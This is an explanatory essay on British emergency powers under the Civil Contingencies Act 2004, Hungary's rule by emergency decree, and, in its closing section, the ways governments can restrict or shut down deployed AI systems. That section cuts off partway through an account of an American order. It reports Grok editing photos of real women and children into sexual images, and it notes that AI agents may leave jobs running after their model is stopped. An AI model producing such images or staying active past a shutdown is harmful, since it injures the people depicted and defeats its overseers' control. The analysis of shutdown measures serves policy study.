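The requirement that a measure be linked to the emergency rules out more uses of the power than it might seem to. In September 2019 Parliament passed an Act to prevent the United Kingdom from leaving the European Union without an agreement. Some supporters of Brexit suggested that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, could use emergency regulations to avoid asking for the delay that Act required, or to override the law on election dates and call an election. The New Statesman's *Could the government deliver Brexit by declaring a national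 emergency?* (2019) argued that leaving without an agreement might well cause some of the harms listed in the Civil Contingencies Act, but that the government had no obvious grounds for claiming an emergency before that happened.

If leaving without an agreement was the emergency, disapplying the law against it would also have made that emergency more likely. Ministers would have had to argue instead that the delay itself threatened serious damage, and that no milder measure than setting aside a new Act of Parliament would deal with it. A court would probably have rejected this argument. But Part 2 gave the Brexit law no special protection, so the argument would have depended entirely on the facts of the supposed emergency.

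The Act expressly protects only two laws from amendment by emergency regulations: the Human Rights Act and Part 2 itself. The rest of the scheme depends on the protection for Part 2, because without it a minister could use the first set of regulations to abolish the 30-day limit. The wording is slightly loose, since regulations may "disapply or modify" other laws but are only barred from "amending" these two. A minister might argue that suspending the Human Rights Act for a month would leave its text unamended, though it is hard to imagine a court accepting that.

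In a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, the government can also derogate from some of the rights in the Human Rights Act, which means opting out of them for a time. It did this in 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects, using a separate order under the Human Rights Act, but the House of Lords quashed that order in 2004. A derogation would not be an amendment by emergency regulations, so section 23 would not prevent one. Moosavian and colleagues do not think that using Part 2 would necessarily require a derogation. It would depend on what the regulations did.

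Part 2 contains no express power to detain people without trial, but the ministers who sponsored the bill refused to rule it out. Moosavian and colleagues are not sure that section 22 forbids it. They add that ministers could avoid any doubt by taking a power to give directions and enforcing those directions through arrest and a minor criminal offence.

Regulations also may not force anyone into military service, or ban a strike or any activity connected with one. The strike protection is wider than the one in the 1920 Act, under which regulations could not make it an offence to take part in a strike or peacefully persuade others to join. If tanker drivers went on strike, ministers could still have soldiers drive the tankers.

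Regulations may create only three kinds of offence: breaking the regulations, disobeying an order given under them, and obstructing someone who is carrying them out. These offences must be tried in the lowest criminal courts, and the maximum prison sentence is three months. The maximum fine is "level 5", the top of the standard scale, but level 5 fines in England and Wales have had no upper limit since 2015. Regulations may not change criminal procedure, so a minister could not use them to abolish jury trial during an emergency.

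### Seven days and thirty days

A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament (formally present them) as soon as is reasonably practicable. Under section 27 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days, counting the day of laying. Approved regulations last for at most 30 days, counting from the day they were made, under section 26.

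Suppose the Home Secretary makes the water regulations on 1 March and lays them on 2 March. They lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses have approved them, in which case they lapse at the end of 30 March. The regulations can set an earlier end date, and ministers can revoke them early. If Parliament is in recess or between sessions and is not due back by 5 March, section 28 requires it to be recalled to meet by then. The section does not mention a Parliament that has been dissolved for an election, so Lord Lucas's question about an attack during an election campaign has no clear answer in the text.

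The seven days start when ministers lay the regulations before Parliament, not when the regulations are made. If ministers took until 10 March to lay them, the deadline for a vote would move to 16 March, and the regulations would be in force throughout. Only the duty to lay them as soon as reasonably practicable prevents such a delay.

Parliament has more control over these regulations than over most. Members can rarely amend a statutory instrument, but the two Houses can amend or end these regulations at any time by passing matching resolutions. The change takes effect the next day unless they choose another time. In the first week, either House can end the regulations by withholding its approval. After that, both Houses must agree to end them, so if the House of Lords changed its mind on 15 March, it could not end them without the Commons.

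Ending the regulations does not undo what people did under them. If officials destroy a contaminated herd on 4 March and the Commons rejects the regulations on 6 March, the destruction remains lawful. Richard Allan, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, worried that this might leave farmers without compensation. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), a transcript of the Commons committee's debate, the minister Douglas Alexander replied that anyone with a claim could still go to court, because that right came from the general law, not the regulations. He also said that a person convicted of an offence under the regulations would stay convicted.

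### Renewal without limit

The 30-day limit applies to each set of regulations, not to the emergency. On 31 March the Home Secretary could make identical new regulations, with no interruption for the drivers.

| | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Secretary makes the regulations | 1 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| Home Secretary lays them before Parliament | 2 March | 1 April | 1 May |
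| Last day in force if either House does not approve | 8 March | 7 April | 7 May |
| Last day in force if both Houses approve | 30 March | 29 April | 29 May |

The Act does not limit the number of sets of emergency regulations. Each set needs a new statement and new approval, and the conditions must still hold, but the series could in principle continue for years.

Allan wanted to remove the power to make further regulations, so that a government needing more than 30 days would have to pass an Act. The Conservative Oliver Heald proposed a limit of 90 days for any one emergency, which would have run out on 29 May in this example. He asked whether Alexander wanted to live in a country where such regulations could go on "for years with no end date in sight".

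Alexander called a fixed limit "arbitrary and inflexible". He said an emergency might outlast it by a few days, and passing an Act for so short a time would make little sense. He also pointed out that the 1920 Act had let governments keep regulations in force by monthly proclamation without asking Parliament again, whereas the bill required a vote each time. The committee rejected Heald's amendment by nine votes to seven.

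Alexander's objection is strong against Allan's proposal, since a government might not know after 30 days how long an emergency would last. It is weaker against Heald's, since 90 days is long enough to prepare a bill in case it is needed. Allan noted that the anti-terrorism Act of 2001 had taken far less time. Heald's amendment could also have allowed one short extension for an emergency that was nearly over.

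Allan's deeper worry was that the votes might mean little, because a government with a majority could get the same approval every month. Alexander took this as an attack on the voters who had given Labour its majority. Allan answered that the Act might last 50, 60 or 70 years, and nobody could say what kind of party would be in power by then.

Section 27 also does not prevent ministers from making new regulations after Parliament has refused to approve the old ones, a gap that got less attention. If the Commons voted down the water regulations on 8 March, the Home Secretary could make the same regulations on 9 March, and they would stay in force for at least another week. A court might well find this an abuse of the power, and a government that tried it would be in serious political trouble.

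### How far the courts could go

Scholars agree that the power is extremely broad. Mazarelo quotes Clive Walker, who wrote a guide to the Act, calling the Part 2 powers "of awesome scope". Moosavian and colleagues, who include Walker, call the list of possible uses "sweeping". Walker and Andrew Blick write in the Law Gazette article *Disdain of past legislation* that the Act gives the government "all conceivable powers".

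Walker and his co-authors nevertheless admire the Act. They think its frequent votes, short time limits and openness to challenge in court make it safer than the public health laws that ministers have used in its place. But they are comparing it with other emergency laws, several of which have weak safeguards, so the comparison does not show whether Part 2 has enough.

Section 30 gives courts their strongest remedy by letting judges quash emergency regulations that breach a protected right, even if they change an Act. A court could also quash regulations that went beyond what Part 2 allows, for example by creating an offence with a six-month prison sentence.

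It is less clear how closely judges would examine the minister's view of the emergency. The tests require the minister to be "satisfied", but do not require the minister to be reasonable. Moosavian and colleagues think this is one of the Act's more pressing problems, and cite *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942). At the time, the Home Secretary could detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations. The House of Lords held that he did not have to show a court his reasons.

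The danger is probably smaller than that case implies, because later judges disowned the decision. In 1976, in a case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords considered an Act that applied where a minister was "satisfied" that a council was behaving unreasonably. It held that courts could check whether the facts behind the minister's view existed and whether he had understood the law correctly, and it ruled against him. A Home Secretary who claimed that the reservoirs were contaminated when every test had come back clean would therefore probably lose. But judges tend to defer more to ministers on questions of security or scientific risk, where the evidence may be secret or disputed. They might defer even more when a minister had only a few hours to decide.

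The government refused to write protection for laws of constitutional importance into the Act, and relies on the courts to supply it. According to the Cabinet Office notes, the government's legislative drafters advised that emergency regulations could not make substantive amendments to provisions "of constitutional significance". They based this on the usual principles for interpreting powers that Parliament gives to ministers, and on the limits in the Act.

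The advice is plausible. Courts read Henry VIII powers narrowly where there is doubt, and they have long refused to treat general words as permission to override fundamental rights. A judge could hold that a power to make provision "of any kind" did not extend to abolishing the Scottish Parliament, however plain the words look. The judge could also reach that conclusion by applying the requirement that regulations be appropriate and proportionate. But the advice does not bind a court, and no court has had to consider the question. It also leaves open which provisions have constitutional significance and when a change to one is substantive. Moosavian and colleagues think the breadth of Part 2 makes regulations under it harder to challenge than those made under narrower laws.

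Delay in the courts would also help the minister. Liberty's challenge to the protest regulations of June 2023 took eleven months to succeed in the High Court. Emergency regulations made at the same time would have lapsed ten months before the ruling. Judges can hear an urgent case within days and suspend a measure while they consider it, but they would have to be willing to do so during an emergency, on incomplete evidence, and against a minister whose regulations both Houses might have approved that week.

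## After 2004: the British power left unused and a similar power used in Hungary

No minister has used the power to override Acts in the 22 years since 2004, though critics at the time feared that ministers would be too quick to use it. The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that the Part 2 powers "have never been used". They went unused even during the pandemic, when the government ordered almost the whole population to stay at home. It is hard to think of an event that better fits the Act's definition of an emergency.

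Hungary's government had a similar power from March 2020 and used it constantly, issuing more than a thousand decrees in under five years.

### Why ministers passed over Part 2 in 2020

When the coronavirus reached Britain, ministers could have made emergency regulations under Part 2. Instead, they used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which allows regulations to control the spread of infection, and asked Parliament for a new Act.

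The Coronavirus Act 2020 went through Parliament in less than a week and became law on 25 March. It contained a long list of ready-made powers and changes to existing law, such as wider use of video links in court. It also postponed the local elections due that May, which was roughly the procedure Fiona Mactaggart had recommended in 2004 for deferring an election.

Ministers imposed the lockdown in England by regulations they made on 26 March under the 1984 Act, although many people assume that the Coronavirus Act imposed it. They had first used the 1984 Act against the virus on 10 February.

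On 19 March, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, gave MPs a legal reason for not using Part 2. He said that, according to legal experts, the government had known about the problem for too long for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act, so a court might have overturned the regulations. This is a weak reading of the definition in section 19, which lists human illness and does not require an emergency to be a surprise. The argument is stronger when applied to the separate condition that new rules must be needed urgently, since a government with a bill almost ready might struggle to show that it could not wait a few days. But this reasoning would not have applied to the lockdown, which ministers announced on a Monday and brought into force on the Thursday.

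A better reason is that Part 2 requires ministers to look first at the laws they already have, which included the 1984 Act. Using that Act still carried legal risk. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, argued that it did not allow ministers to confine healthy people to their homes. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in December 2020, in a case brought by the businessman Simon Dolan, but by then the country had lived under such rules for much of the year.

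The Cabinet Office (2022) later gave a simpler account in its review of the Act, writing that ministers had carefully considered using Part 2 for the pandemic but had not needed it.

### Three sets of rules compared

The choice made a considerable difference to Parliament, because the three laws have very different rules on scrutiny.

| | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act | Urgent regulations under the 1984 Act | Coronavirus Act 2020 |
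|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers can do | Almost anything an Act could do | Impose restrictions to control infection | Use the particular powers in the Act |
| First vote | Within seven days of laying | Within 28 days of making, not counting long parliamentary breaks | Before the powers existed, on the bill |
| Expiry date | At most 30 days | None in the Act, so ministers choose | Two years for most of the temporary powers |
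| Later votes | Both Houses, on each new set | None while a set of regulations lasts | The Commons, every six months |
| Changes by Parliament | Both Houses can amend the regulations | Members can only approve or reject | Members could amend the bill, but later votes were on keeping the temporary powers as a whole |
| Courts | Can quash the regulations | Can quash the regulations | Cannot quash the Act |

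For example, ministers made the lockdown regulations just after Parliament began its Easter break, and the days of the break did not count towards the 28 days. The Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect.

Under Part 2, the government would have had to recall Parliament and win a vote in both Houses within a week of laying the regulations. Even if approved, the regulations would have lapsed on 24 April. To extend the lockdown to 4 May, ministers would have needed a second set of regulations and probably a second pair of votes, and members could have amended either set.

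The Coronavirus Act does somewhat better in the comparison. Members at least voted on it in advance, and ministers added the six-monthly vote to the bill under pressure. But members had only a week to consider a long bill, and no court could quash the Act once Parliament had passed it.

### Do strict safeguards push ministers towards weaker laws?

The legal scholar Clive Walker thinks the safeguards on Part 2 help explain why nobody uses it. As Mason (2026) summarises his argument in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, a paper for the University of Exeter, politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control, and they are reluctant to submit to the Act's frequent votes and to court challenges. If he is right, the safeguards that critics won in 2004 helped deter ministers from using the power, and the public ended up with less protection than a slightly laxer Act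 might have given them.

The pandemic fits Walker's argument well, and he made that argument in 2014, so he did not invent it to explain 2020. But the fit does not prove that ministers wanted to avoid scrutiny. Mason writes that officials still disagree about why the government did not use Part 2.

The history of the 1920 Act also counts somewhat against Walker's argument. That Act too required both Houses to approve regulations within seven days of laying, yet governments used it repeatedly. They stopped using it once they had narrower laws, long before the 2004 safeguards existed.

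This supports the government's reply that it uses specific laws because they are better. The Cabinet Office argued in 2022 that Parliament has already examined such laws and judged them proportionate to the situations they cover, and that the people who apply or must obey them know what they contain. It called the conditions on Part 2 "deliberately stringent" and said they ensured that new emergency laws went through Parliament in the normal way wherever possible.

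The reply is convincing for a fuel shortage, where a minister uses an Energy Act for the purpose Parliament intended, but much less so for the lockdown. Parliament had examined the 1984 Act's powers over infection, but few members probably imagined a minister using them to close most of the country's shops and keep tens of millions of people at home. Parliament also voted 39 days after the event, which had not been the "normal way" of legislating. Walker may be wrong about ministers' motives but still right that the safeguards on Part 2 protect people only when ministers choose to use Part 2.

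Parliament could deal with this by tightening the other laws, making Part 2 easier to use, or both. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee saw a case in 2020 for using Part 2 as a stopgap, to give members more time to examine the coronavirus bill. The Lords Constitution Committee wanted ministers to consult Parliament on draft emergency laws before they were needed. In a January 2023 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer reminded the House of that recommendation and asked for a quick review of the 2004 Act.

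In 2025, the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that both Houses of Parliament should normally approve far-reaching regulations under public health laws before they take effect. Where ministers could not wait, the regulations should typically expire within two months, and ministers should report to Parliament every two months on their use of the powers. The Inquiry also asked the government to consider using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a framework until Parliament could pass a more specific Act.

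The UK government responded to the two recommendations in March 2026. It agreed to review Part 2, which has strict safeguards, and to consider whether those safeguards needed adjusting. It made no firm promise to strengthen the weak safeguards in public health laws. It agreed that expiry dates and reports "can be useful mechanisms", but said that the right procedure would depend on the emergency and would be a matter for the government of the day. That leaves the choice with the ministers whom the Inquiry wanted to restrain.

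The promise to reconsider Part 2 is also a change of position. In 2022 the Cabinet Office concluded that the "triple lock" conditions should stay as they were. It noted that 77 per cent of respondents to its question on them opposed any change, although most of the evidence came from councils, emergency services and other local bodies, which the conditions are not meant to restrain. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the public whether the conditions were "still appropriate". The consultation closed on 4 October, and the government promised to respond within twelve weeks if it could.

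The Inquiry suggested that the review also look at the Act's time limits. There seems little reason to relax them if Part 2 is to be used only until Parliament can pass a proper Act. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week, so 30 days, with the option of renewal, should be enough. Ministers would need longer mainly if they intended to keep governing under Part 2 instead of seeking a new Act.

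These reviews are a weak substitute for the expiry date that the Lords wanted in 2004. The law requires a review every five years only of the regulations on local planning. Governments have chosen to review the rest of the Act at the same time, but Part 2 stays in force whatever they find. Some of Part 2 is already out of date. The government closed its regional offices in 2010, yet the Act still provided for a coordinator in each English region when the 2022 review recommended abolishing the post.

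### Criticism of Part 2 as a law for wartime

Other critics think Part 2 is too weak. Mason says that people who study the subject widely regard it as inadequate for a war against an enemy of similar strength. He compares it with the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which Parliament passed on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain entered the Second World War. The government made 377 regulations under wartime powers, on matters ranging from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

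Part 2 expressly covers war, but its limits on conscription, strikes and prison sentences, and the need for monthly renewal, would make it awkward to use in a long one. The example of 1939 suggests that a separate Act, prepared in advance, may be a better answer than a stronger Part 2. Mason worries that there may be no time to pass one, because an enemy might begin with sabotage and cyberattacks, making it hard to tell when war is about to start.

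The government's Strategic Defence Review proposed such a law in 2025, a Defence Readiness Bill with "powers in reserve" to protect public services and infrastructure and to mobilise industry. Mason expects the bill no earlier than 2027 and says its scope is unclear. In a July 2026 debate published in Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*, one speaker wanted the bill to require stockpiles and to let the government divert national resources to the armed forces, with annual reports to Parliament. Like the critics in 2004, Mason argues that the public should debate such powers while there is still time to make them reversible.

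On 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee added a broader complaint in its report *Are we ready?*, writing that "legislation and regulations also need updating". Its example was the unclear status of medicines and blood supplies among the services that the country officially treats as critical. The committee's main recommendations, which it listed in *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), include a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a legal basis for the local forums that plan for emergencies. None concerns the power to override Acts.

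One of the committee's findings does bear on that power. It warned that existing plans deal with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or trigger one another. The government's preference for specific laws has the same weakness. If a cyberattack cut off electricity, payments and hospital records at once, ministers might have to combine powers from half a dozen Acts, and a general power would look more attractive than it did in 2020.

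### Hungary's law of March 2020

Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, provides for several kinds of emergency. In one, called a "state of danger", the government can issue decrees that suspend Acts of Parliament or depart from them. News reports often translate the term as "state of emergency", which is the name of a different emergency regime.

The Hungarian government declared a state of danger over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020. Under Article 53 of the constitution at the time, an emergency decree lapsed after 15 days unless Parliament authorised the government to extend it. On paper, this was stricter than the British limit of 30 days.

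On 30 March Parliament voted by 137 to 53 to pass an Act that largely removed it. The Act repeated that the government could suspend Acts by decree, depart from their provisions and take other extraordinary measures, as long as these were necessary and proportionate to fighting the epidemic and its effects. It also authorised the government to keep its decrees in force until the state of danger ended, and the government itself decided when that would be. Horváth (2026) points out in *Government by Decree* that this was a blanket approval, covering even decrees that had not yet been written.

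The British Act would not have allowed a single vote of this kind, because members vote on each set of regulations once they can read it. But the British Parliament could pass an Act to change that rule, much as Hungary's did.

The Hungarian government defended the law by arguing that nobody knew how long the epidemic would last, and that if too many members fell ill for Parliament to meet, decrees that protected people's health might lapse after 15 days. It also pointed out that Parliament could withdraw the authorisation at any time. Critics compared the law with the one that gave Hitler power to legislate in 1933.

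The comparison with 1933 was excessive, but Parliament's right of withdrawal was a poor safeguard. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party and its ally held two thirds of the seats, so Parliament was never likely to use it. The Hungarian law also let ministers continue the measures without a vote on renewal. A government with a majority could win such votes repeatedly, as Richard Allan had warned in Britain, but they oblige ministers to defend the measures in public.

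### From the pandemic to the war

The government ended this first state of danger on 18 June 2020, after about three months, and its supporters said this proved the critics wrong. A revised health law replaced it and allowed the government to declare a "health crisis" for up to six months at a time and to restrict shops, travel and gatherings by decree.

On 4 November, as infections rose again, the government declared a new state of danger. Parliament's next authorisation was limited to 90 days, but members kept extending the government's powers. According to Horváth, the government kept the state of danger in place even after lifting most health restrictions in late 2021 and early 2022.

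In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine. Hungary's constitution did not yet let the government declare a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, so for three months the government issued decrees about the effects of the war under the emergency it had declared for the coronavirus. In May Parliament amended the constitution to cover such wars. The government declared a state of danger over the war in Ukraine the same day, and for a week the two emergencies overlapped.

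From November 2022 the constitution again set a time limit, now of 30 days. The government could extend the state of danger beyond that if Parliament agreed and the original cause still existed. Parliament agreed to extensions of about six months at a time. The official purpose was to avert the war's effects on Hungary, so the second condition was easy to meet while the war continued. Horváth objects that the government never explained why ordinary laws could not deal with those effects. No other European country except Ukraine responded to the war with a constitutional emergency of this kind.

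### What the decrees did

Horváth examined every government decree issued between 11 March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of the 3,160 decrees, 1,081 were emergency decrees, or about one in three. Together, the emergency decrees departed from more than 200 pieces of legislation. He found more than a hundred emergency decrees with no discernible connection to either the pandemic or the war.

That is roughly a tenth of the total. Horváth counted only decrees with no visible link at all, so the share may seem lower than the critics' language would suggest. A war next door affects prices, energy and trade, so a government can connect many decrees to it. The government also gave little or no explanation of most decrees, which made any claimed link hard to check.

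The decrees covered a wide range of subjects. In 2025 one forbade banks to remove cash machines, and another gave the justice minister full access to the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. Some decrees helped the governing party more directly. In Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025), the co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, said, for example, that during the 2022 election campaign the government had lifted confidentiality rules on tax information so that the prime minister could send people letters.

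The clearest abuse came near the end, on 3 February 2026, when the government issued a decree ending court cases brought by Budapest and other opposition-run cities. The cases challenged a "solidarity contribution", a tax that moved money from richer municipalities to the national budget. Judges had repeatedly ruled that they could hear such cases, according to JURIST's *HRW criticizes Hungary termination of court cases on municipal tax*. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called the decree a severe blow to the rule of law. It is hard to see how the war in Ukraine could have required the government to end these cases.

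Hungarian law, like the British Act, required emergency measures to deal with the emergency. Such a rule works only if someone enforces it, and Hungary's Constitutional Court did not. In 2025 it considered 24 cases about emergency measures and decided none of them on the substance. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other fifteen because the government had already repealed the rules being challenged. British judges may well be more willing to intervene, but they would have the same difficulty, because regulations that lapse after 30 days may be gone before a court can rule on them.

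*How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* (Mészáros, 2024) argues that this pattern shows a government using emergencies to expand its own power, even when the country was in no immediate danger. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) described the result as a "carte blanche mandate". Parliament had approved every extension, as the constitution required, and this was the government's best defence in these years. But the votes did little to restrain the government, because its own members made up most of the chamber.

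### The end of the state of danger

In October 2025 Parliament approved the last extension, which ran until 13 May 2026 and so covered the general election in April. The Helsinki Committee's co-chair told Telex that the government could not postpone the vote but could use decrees to redraw constituencies or limit campaigning, though he did not expect anything so drastic. The election went ahead, and Orbán lost office.

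His successor, Péter Magyar, announced on 14 May that Hungary was "saying goodbye to rule by decree", as European Pravda's *Hungary’s Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026) reported. According to the European Commission, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026), the state of danger expired on 13 May and the new government did not extend it. The expiry date had not restrained Orbán's government, but it let the emergency end without a vote once a government no longer wanted it.

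Many of the emergency rules outlasted the state of danger, because Orbán's majority had passed Acts during 2025 and early 2026 that turned most of the recent emergency measures into ordinary law. The new Parliament has to repeal any of these measures it does not want to keep.

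## Ways to stop or change a deployed AI system, and orders already made

An emergency regulation changes the law as soon as it comes into force, but an order against an AI system has no effect on the system until someone with access to the right computers acts on it, and that person may only be able to do a cruder version of what the government wanted. Italy gave such an order in 2023, Indonesia and Malaysia in January 2026, and the United States in June 2026. In the American case, the company cut off all its customers because it could not tell which of them the order covered.

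### From limits on users to closing a data centre

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early list of options for a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The list has changed little since. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats it and adds that developers need to monitor their models constantly and decide beforehand what would trigger each measure.

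Both papers are about companies acting on their own initiative. A government could order any of the same measures, and it has others, such as telling internet providers to block a service. The table covers this wider range, roughly from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates for a model whose weights the developer has kept private.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How fast | What else stops | How to undo it |
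|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar certain users or uses | Developer, host or deployer | Hours, if the company can already identify them | Harmless work by the same people | Reopen the accounts |
| Slow the service, for example by capping requests per hour | Developer or host | Minutes to hours | Large automated jobs, harmful or not | Raise the cap |
| Change the model's behaviour | Mainly the developer | Days or weeks for a filter, often longer for retraining | Harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones | Remove the filter or go back to the old weights |
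| Return to an earlier version | Developer, or a host that has kept a copy | Hours, if the earlier version is still running | Tools that only work with the newer version | Switch forward again |
| Block the service in one country | Developer or internet providers | Hours to days | Every use in that country, except by people who get round the block | Lift the block |
| Suspend the model everywhere | Developer, together with any other hosts | Hours | Every use in every country | Switch it back on |
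| Close a data centre | Host | Minutes to hours | Unrelated services in the same building | Restart and check every service, which may take days |

The harm a measure does depends heavily on its exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company caps requests per hour, but exempts customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services and energy firms. It contacts other critical customers to help them move to a different system. This only works if somebody has listed the exempt customers in advance, because an official who starts asking which hospitals use a model after an attack has begun will probably get the answer too late.

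It is also much easier to limit who can use a model before many people are using it. In June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept that first release within the United States. Because the model was new, few people lost anything they relied on.

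Returning to an earlier version is often the least harmful way to deal with a fault in a new one, but customers cannot always switch overnight. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns businesses that they may first have to check a substitute model against their contracts, data-handling rules and industry regulations. A hospital that had tested one version for drafting discharge letters might well want to test the older one before using it.

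Some MPs want the proposed British last-resort power to include closing data centres. This may work well against a system that runs in one place. But *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the financial technology trade publication A-Team Insight, points out that companies design large services to keep going when one site fails. A service might continue from another country, while the closure shut down trading systems and cut off other businesses' records in the same building. An AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may also have started jobs that continue after the model has stopped.

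A-Team Insight therefore recommends narrower measures, such as cancelling a system's login credentials, freezing its waiting tasks and cutting off its access to sensitive data. These do less damage, but the operator needs to know where the system runs and what depends on it. Otherwise, the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down much else along with it.

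O'Brien and colleagues count destroying the model as a form of shutdown. There is little need for a temporary emergency power to include this, because if a developer deletes every copy of the weights, ending the order does not restore the model.

### Models that anyone can download

O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their proposals because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". Copying a model file costs almost nothing, the developer has no complete record of who holds it, and a copy keeps working without further contact with the developer.

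In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and other companies were soon running the model on their own computers. This did not matter much for the authority's purpose, which was to stop Italians' data from going to DeepSeek. The order would have achieved very little if the concern had been a dangerous capability of the model itself.

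A government could still tell download sites to remove the file and commercial hosts within its reach to stop running the model. That might help with the largest models, which few private individuals can run. However, the people who obeyed would mostly be lawful users, so a hospital would lose its tool while a criminal group with its own servers could keep running the model.

### Italy and ChatGPT

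Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced its order against OpenAI on 31 March 2023. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which lets national regulators restrict or ban the processing of personal data.

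Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user has typed, so OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT throughout Italy.

In April the Garante set conditions for the service's return. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, with changes that satisfied the regulator for the time being.

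The Garante finished its investigation in December 2024 and fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT became available again in Italy.

Because the ban was sudden and affected only one country, economists could use it to study what happens when people lose access to an AI system. The best-known study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half. It compared the records of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

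"Output" in that figure meant only the chance that a programmer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 per cent. The fall lasted two working days and occurred only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

The economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured the change from the four working days before the ban to the four after it, and compared Italy's change with that in the other countries. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of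 Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the overall output of Italian programmers, though users became somewhat less likely to finish dealing with reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers, crudely defined as anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from around 23 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that took time to correct, or had been distracting them.

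Many Italians also seem to have got round the ban. In the days after it began, there was a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of the anonymity network Tor. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the ban, found that the searches returned to normal once ChatGPT came back. It also estimated that programmers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban, so the two studies disagree on whether there was an overall loss.

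All of this evidence is about 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and GitHub Copilot, a rival tool for writing code, still worked in Italy. The studies are a poor guide to what would happen if a government suspended a major model now. Many companies have since built models into software that runs without anyone typing a question, and they could not get around a suspension by having employees disguise their location.

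### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

The orders of January 2026 concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into his social network X. From late December, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok often did so, and posted the results publicly.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator did the same a day later under the Communications and Multimedia Act. It had already sent X and xAI two notices that month, and complained that the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse.

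Malaysia unblocked Grok on 23 January and Indonesia did so on 1 February, both after X promised or introduced safeguards. Indonesia said it would restore its block if the abuse returned. The blocks were far from complete, since neither country blocked X itself and some people could still use Grok through it. But the orders seem to have served mainly to put pressure on the company, and an incomplete block may be enough for that.

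The company was also under pressure elsewhere. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the social network to paying subscribers. Critics in Britain said this turned the abuse into a premium service. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

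It is hard to say which government deserves credit for the change in Grok's behaviour, but the change addressed the harm for users in every country. The national blocks had also stopped Indonesians and Malaysians from using Grok for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter.

### The American order against Anthropic

The American order had the widest effect of the four. Anthropic, an American developer, released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems.

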